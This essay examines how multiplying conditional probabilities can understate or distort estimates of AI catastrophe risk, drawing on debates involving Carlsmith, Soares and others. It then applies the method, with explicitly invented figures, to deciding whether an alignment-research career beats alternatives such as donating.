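| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |

Splitting a premise in two shouldn't change the combined probability. If a premise has a 70% chance of being true, its two halves should get about 84% each, but a cautious person may well give both of them 70%. Someone who gives 70% to each of Shlegeris's five cruxes gets a combined probability of 17%. With seven premises at 70% each, the result is 8%, even if the longer list only divides the same argument more finely.

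In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps, which ranged from 16% to 95%, and got a 0.4% chance of AI that does nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less by 2043. They argued that getting above 10% would require unreasonably high probabilities for the steps. Their threshold is demanding and 2043 is still far away, so nobody can yet say they were wrong. But 0.4% is far below most forecasts made in late 2026, including those with fairly similar thresholds, which is reason to suspect that the method is partly responsible.

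Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, so Kaufman had a personal interest in defending the method. He replied that he had estimated each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones had gone well. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before starting what probability would lead him to sign up. He agreed that it is hard to imagine several surprises and fully take in what they would imply. But businesses routinely estimate how many potential customers will get through each stage of a sale, and he thought they do much better this way than by guessing the total.

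Kaufman is right that two bad examples don't discredit the method. But its good record in sales may not carry over to AI, because a business can measure how many customers it loses at each stage and correct its estimates, while there are no past cases of AGI development to check estimates against.

### More than one route to disaster

The same dispute arose over Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI, which he also got by multiplying the probabilities of six premises. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, pointed out that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2^n. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for the three-step version in Carlsmith's appendix. Carlsmith's answer was 5%, and Soares suspected that the number of steps had largely determined it.

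Soares then tested himself. For the three-step version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick figures for the six-step version multiply to about 69%. Adding steps alone lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, even though he was trying to avoid the mistake. He thought both answers were too low.

He also argued that Carlsmith had asked what must happen for disaster, but could equally have asked what must happen for survival. Soares illustrated this with figures that weren't his own. Perhaps survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (a 50% chance), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and researchers who take alignment seriously and deal with it competently (60%). The chance of getting all three is only 22.5%. On this view, disaster could happen in many ways, because missing any one of the three is enough to cause it.

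Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if not all three go right. If it still has an even chance when something on the list goes wrong, the chance of survival is about 61%. He thought some arguments do need every step, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. It takes skill to work out how many separate steps an argument has. Carlsmith thought his own argument had at least two, since people have to build advanced AI and it then has to cause a catastrophe. He accepted that disaster could happen in ways his premises didn't cover, but doubted that those made up most of the danger.

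Soares's argument supports worrying about AI more strongly than it supports doing alignment research. If survival needs all three things in his illustration, there is only a 30% chance that the two unrelated to the technical problem both go right. Raising the chance that the technical problem is manageable by ten percentage points would then raise the chance of survival by only three. Alignment research may also do little to block some of the extra routes to disaster, such as people deliberately misusing an obedient system.

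### The story that sounds too good

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, had a similar argument with a philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, who had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The blogger thought that extinction or permanent loss of control through misaligned AI required five things, each conditional on the ones before:

- People build superintelligent agents: 90%.
- Ordinary training fails to align them: 30%.
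- More sophisticated methods also fail: 30%.
- People don't shut the AI down after near misses: 40%.
- The AI is able to defeat humanity: 80%.

The product is 2.6%. The blogger knew about the multiple stage fallacy and replied that people also make the opposite error, the conjunction fallacy, when they believe a story without multiplying the chances of all its steps.

Harms answered that deciding to assume the earlier steps isn't enough to avoid the fallacy. He showed that careless multiplication can produce alarming results too. If someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next 100 years, without considering what people would have learned from the earlier years, they end up with a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

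The blogger's result changes a lot with small adjustments for what people would learn from each failure. If ordinary training has failed to align AI, alignment is probably harder than he expected. If that lowers the chance that better methods work from 70% to 50%, and the chance of a successful shutdown from 60% to 40%, the risk rises from 2.6% to 6.5%.

But the blogger was right about the opposite error, which is especially tempting when people imagine their own careers. A student might picture herself joining an AI company, inventing a test for deception and stopping a dangerous release. Each added detail makes the story less likely, even though it also makes it easier to picture. If she has a 30% chance of getting the job, a 5% chance of inventing a useful test, a 50% chance that it works on more capable systems and a 50% chance that the company acts on it, the chance of all four happening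 is about 1 in 270.

Even that may be worth trying if the release would have been catastrophic and nobody else would have stopped it. The blogger, who considered himself an optimist, thought his 2.6% figure was reason enough to encourage many of his readers to look for jobs in alignment.

### When premises rise and fall together

Many of these errors come from treating premises as separate when they share a cause. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, AI companies are careful, so there is a 90% chance that researchers find good solutions and a 90% chance that developers use them. In the other, the companies are careless and both chances are 10%. Averaged over the two worlds, each premise has a 50% chance, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. The correct answer is 41%:

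(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.41

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right result if the second one assumes that the first premise is true. If researchers have found a solution, there is a 90% chance that the companies are the careful kind, which makes the chance that developers use the solution 82%. Multiplying this by the 50% chance that researchers find a solution gives 41%. With five such premises, the correct probability that all of them hold is about 30%, nearly ten times the 3% that comes from multiplying the averages.

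Soares thinks general competence is one factor that links the premises about AI. He also argues that if the first few steps of someone's unusual prediction come true, that person probably understood something, and the later steps deserve more confidence. Carlsmith agrees, but sees little connection between how soon AGI arrives and how hard it is to align, apart from the possibility that the same people are right about both. The rapid progress since 2020 should therefore make early warnings about alignment only slightly more credible, because many people who expected rapid progress never thought alignment would be hard.

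### From 58,000 lives to 8,000

In the invented example, one more researcher saves an average of 58,000 people alive today if every other premise holds. Multiplying by Shlegeris's 14% reduces this to about 8,000.

The 58,000 already accounts for the number of researchers in the field, and the 14% covers separate doubts about when AGI arrives, whether early work helps, whether developers use it and whether she has chosen the right kind of research. If she had already lowered the 58,000 because developers might ignore her work, multiplying by Shlegeris's 70% would count that doubt twice.

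Halving any one factor reduces the total to 4,000, and cutting any one to a tenth reduces it to 800. But even certainty that AGI is coming soon, and before any other upheaval, would raise the total only to about 13,500, because Shlegeris already put the probability of this at 60%. The only factor that could grow tenfold is how much a researcher lowers the risk.

Whether such changes matter depends on what else she could do. Giving $50,000 a year to buy bed nets would save about 300 lives over 30 years, and giving $500,000 a year would save about 3,000. The third alternative in the table is a hypothetical biosecurity job that would save 5,000 lives.

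| Best alternative | With 8,000 lives | One factor halved | One factor cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving $50,000 a year | Research, by 27 times | Research, by 13 times | Research, by 2.7 times |
| Giving $500,000 a year | Research, by 2.7 times | Research, by 1.3 times | Giving, by 3.8 times |
| Biosecurity job | Research, by 1.6 times | Biosecurity, by 1.3 times | Biosecurity, by 6 times |

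No single change in the table would make the smaller donation the better choice, but cutting two of the figures to a tenth would. An alternative already close to research in value can overtake it after one modest change.

Changing a premise sometimes changes the value of the alternative career too. If the third job were in AI policy instead of biosecurity, halving the chance that AGI arrives soon would roughly halve the value of both careers, and research would stay ahead. Halving the chance that researchers can make progress in advance would mostly affect research, and could put policy ahead. Someone choosing between two careers in AI safety can therefore spend less time estimating when AGI will arrive than someone choosing between alignment research and malaria work.

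The least reliable factor is the invented figure for how much a researcher lowers the risk. To match the smaller donor, she needs only about a twenty-seventh of the original effect. She would have that effect if doubling a field of 1,000 researchers cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 0.5 in the example. It is easier to judge whether doubling the field would achieve that much than to estimate one person's effect directly.

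Personal fit and replaceability affect the total more than any plausible change to Shlegeris's 95% or 60% would. The total is about 1,600 lives for an average researcher who displaces someone 80% as good, and about 24,000 for someone three times as productive whose job would otherwise have stayed empty.

All these totals assume that unsuccessful research has no effect. If the wrong kind of research does half as much harm as the good kind does good, the total of 8,000 lives falls to 4,000. If it does equal harm, the total is zero however high the stakes are.

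### More danger, less time

Shorter timelines increase the danger and make AGI more likely to arrive during the researcher's career, but they also leave her less time to learn, finish her research and persuade anyone to use it. Soares wrote that most of his hope for survival came from the possibility of having more time than he expected.

Multiplying an average danger by an average contribution hides this conflict, so the table below lists three arrival dates separately, using invented figures. The last two columns show the share of the risk a researcher would remove if AGI arrived on each date.

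| AGI arrives | Probability | Risk of catastrophe | Share removed by a newcomer | Share removed by an experienced researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | 30% | 30% | 2 in a million | 30 in a million |
| In 3–15 years | 40% | 15% | 40 in a million | 40 in a million |
| Later | 30% | 5% | 20 in a million | 20 in a million |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives a reduction in overall risk of about 2.9 in a million for the newcomer and 5.4 in a million for the experienced researcher. Multiplying the averages instead would have given 3.7 in a million for the newcomer.

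Suppose new evidence moves 20 percentage points from the middle row to the top one. The average risk of catastrophe rises from 16.5% to 19.5%. The newcomer's contribution nevertheless falls to 1.8 in a million, because she is more likely to still be in training, while the experienced researcher's rises to 6 in a million. If the 20 points had moved from the bottom row to the middle one instead, the newcomer's contribution would have risen to 3.9 in a million. News that AGI is coming sooner can therefore be a reason for one person to join the field and for another to stay out.

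A harder alignment problem and fiercer competition between companies both increase the danger but make research less likely to reduce it.

### A calculation for your own career

The following steps use the example of a graduate whose best alternative to alignment research is donating $50,000 a year. Her numbers are invented, and readers are meant to replace them with their own.

1. Start with the best realistic alternative. Estimate its value before looking at alignment research, as Kaufman did when he set his threshold for cryonics, and use the same unit and moral values for both. The graduate's donations would save 300 lives, counting only people alive now. If the alternative also depends on AI arriving soon, apply the same doubt to it.

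2. Write out how the research would lead to a safer outcome, from the first job to the system that matters, and mark the unsupported steps as Shlegeris advised. Then list ways the work could do good if that story fails, such as by training people or leading to a job in policy.

3. Estimate the effect if the story comes true, allowing for whoever would otherwise take the job. The graduate expects to displace someone 80% as good, so she would lower the risk by 1.4 in a million and save about 11,500 lives.

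4. Multiply by the remaining probabilities and weightings, assuming each time that the earlier steps have gone well. The graduate gives 90% to transformative AI arriving during her career and 60% to researchers being able to help in advance. She counts early work as worth half as much as the work assumed in step 3, and gives 50% each to developers using the results and to her choosing the right kind of research. These multiply to about 7%, which leaves 780 lives.

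5. Subtract possible harm and add any benefits from the other routes in step 2. The graduate thinks the wrong kind of research would do half as much harm as the right kind does good, which reduces her total to 390 lives. She adds nothing for other routes because she can't yet name one she would be likely to take.

6. Guess the total chance directly, without the steps, and compare it with the product. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises gave 1% directly, but their median figures multiplied to 0.2%. If the gap is large, look for a missing route or for two premises with the same cause. Repeat the calculation separately for early and late AGI if the date changes several of the figures.

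7. Divide the result by the value of the alternative. The graduate gets 1.3, so research loses its lead if any one of her factors is about a quarter lower. Someone who gets 30 can be wrong by a factor of ten and still prefer research. The graduate can't rely on so small a lead, and would do better to try a short research project and recalculate with what she learns about her own ability.
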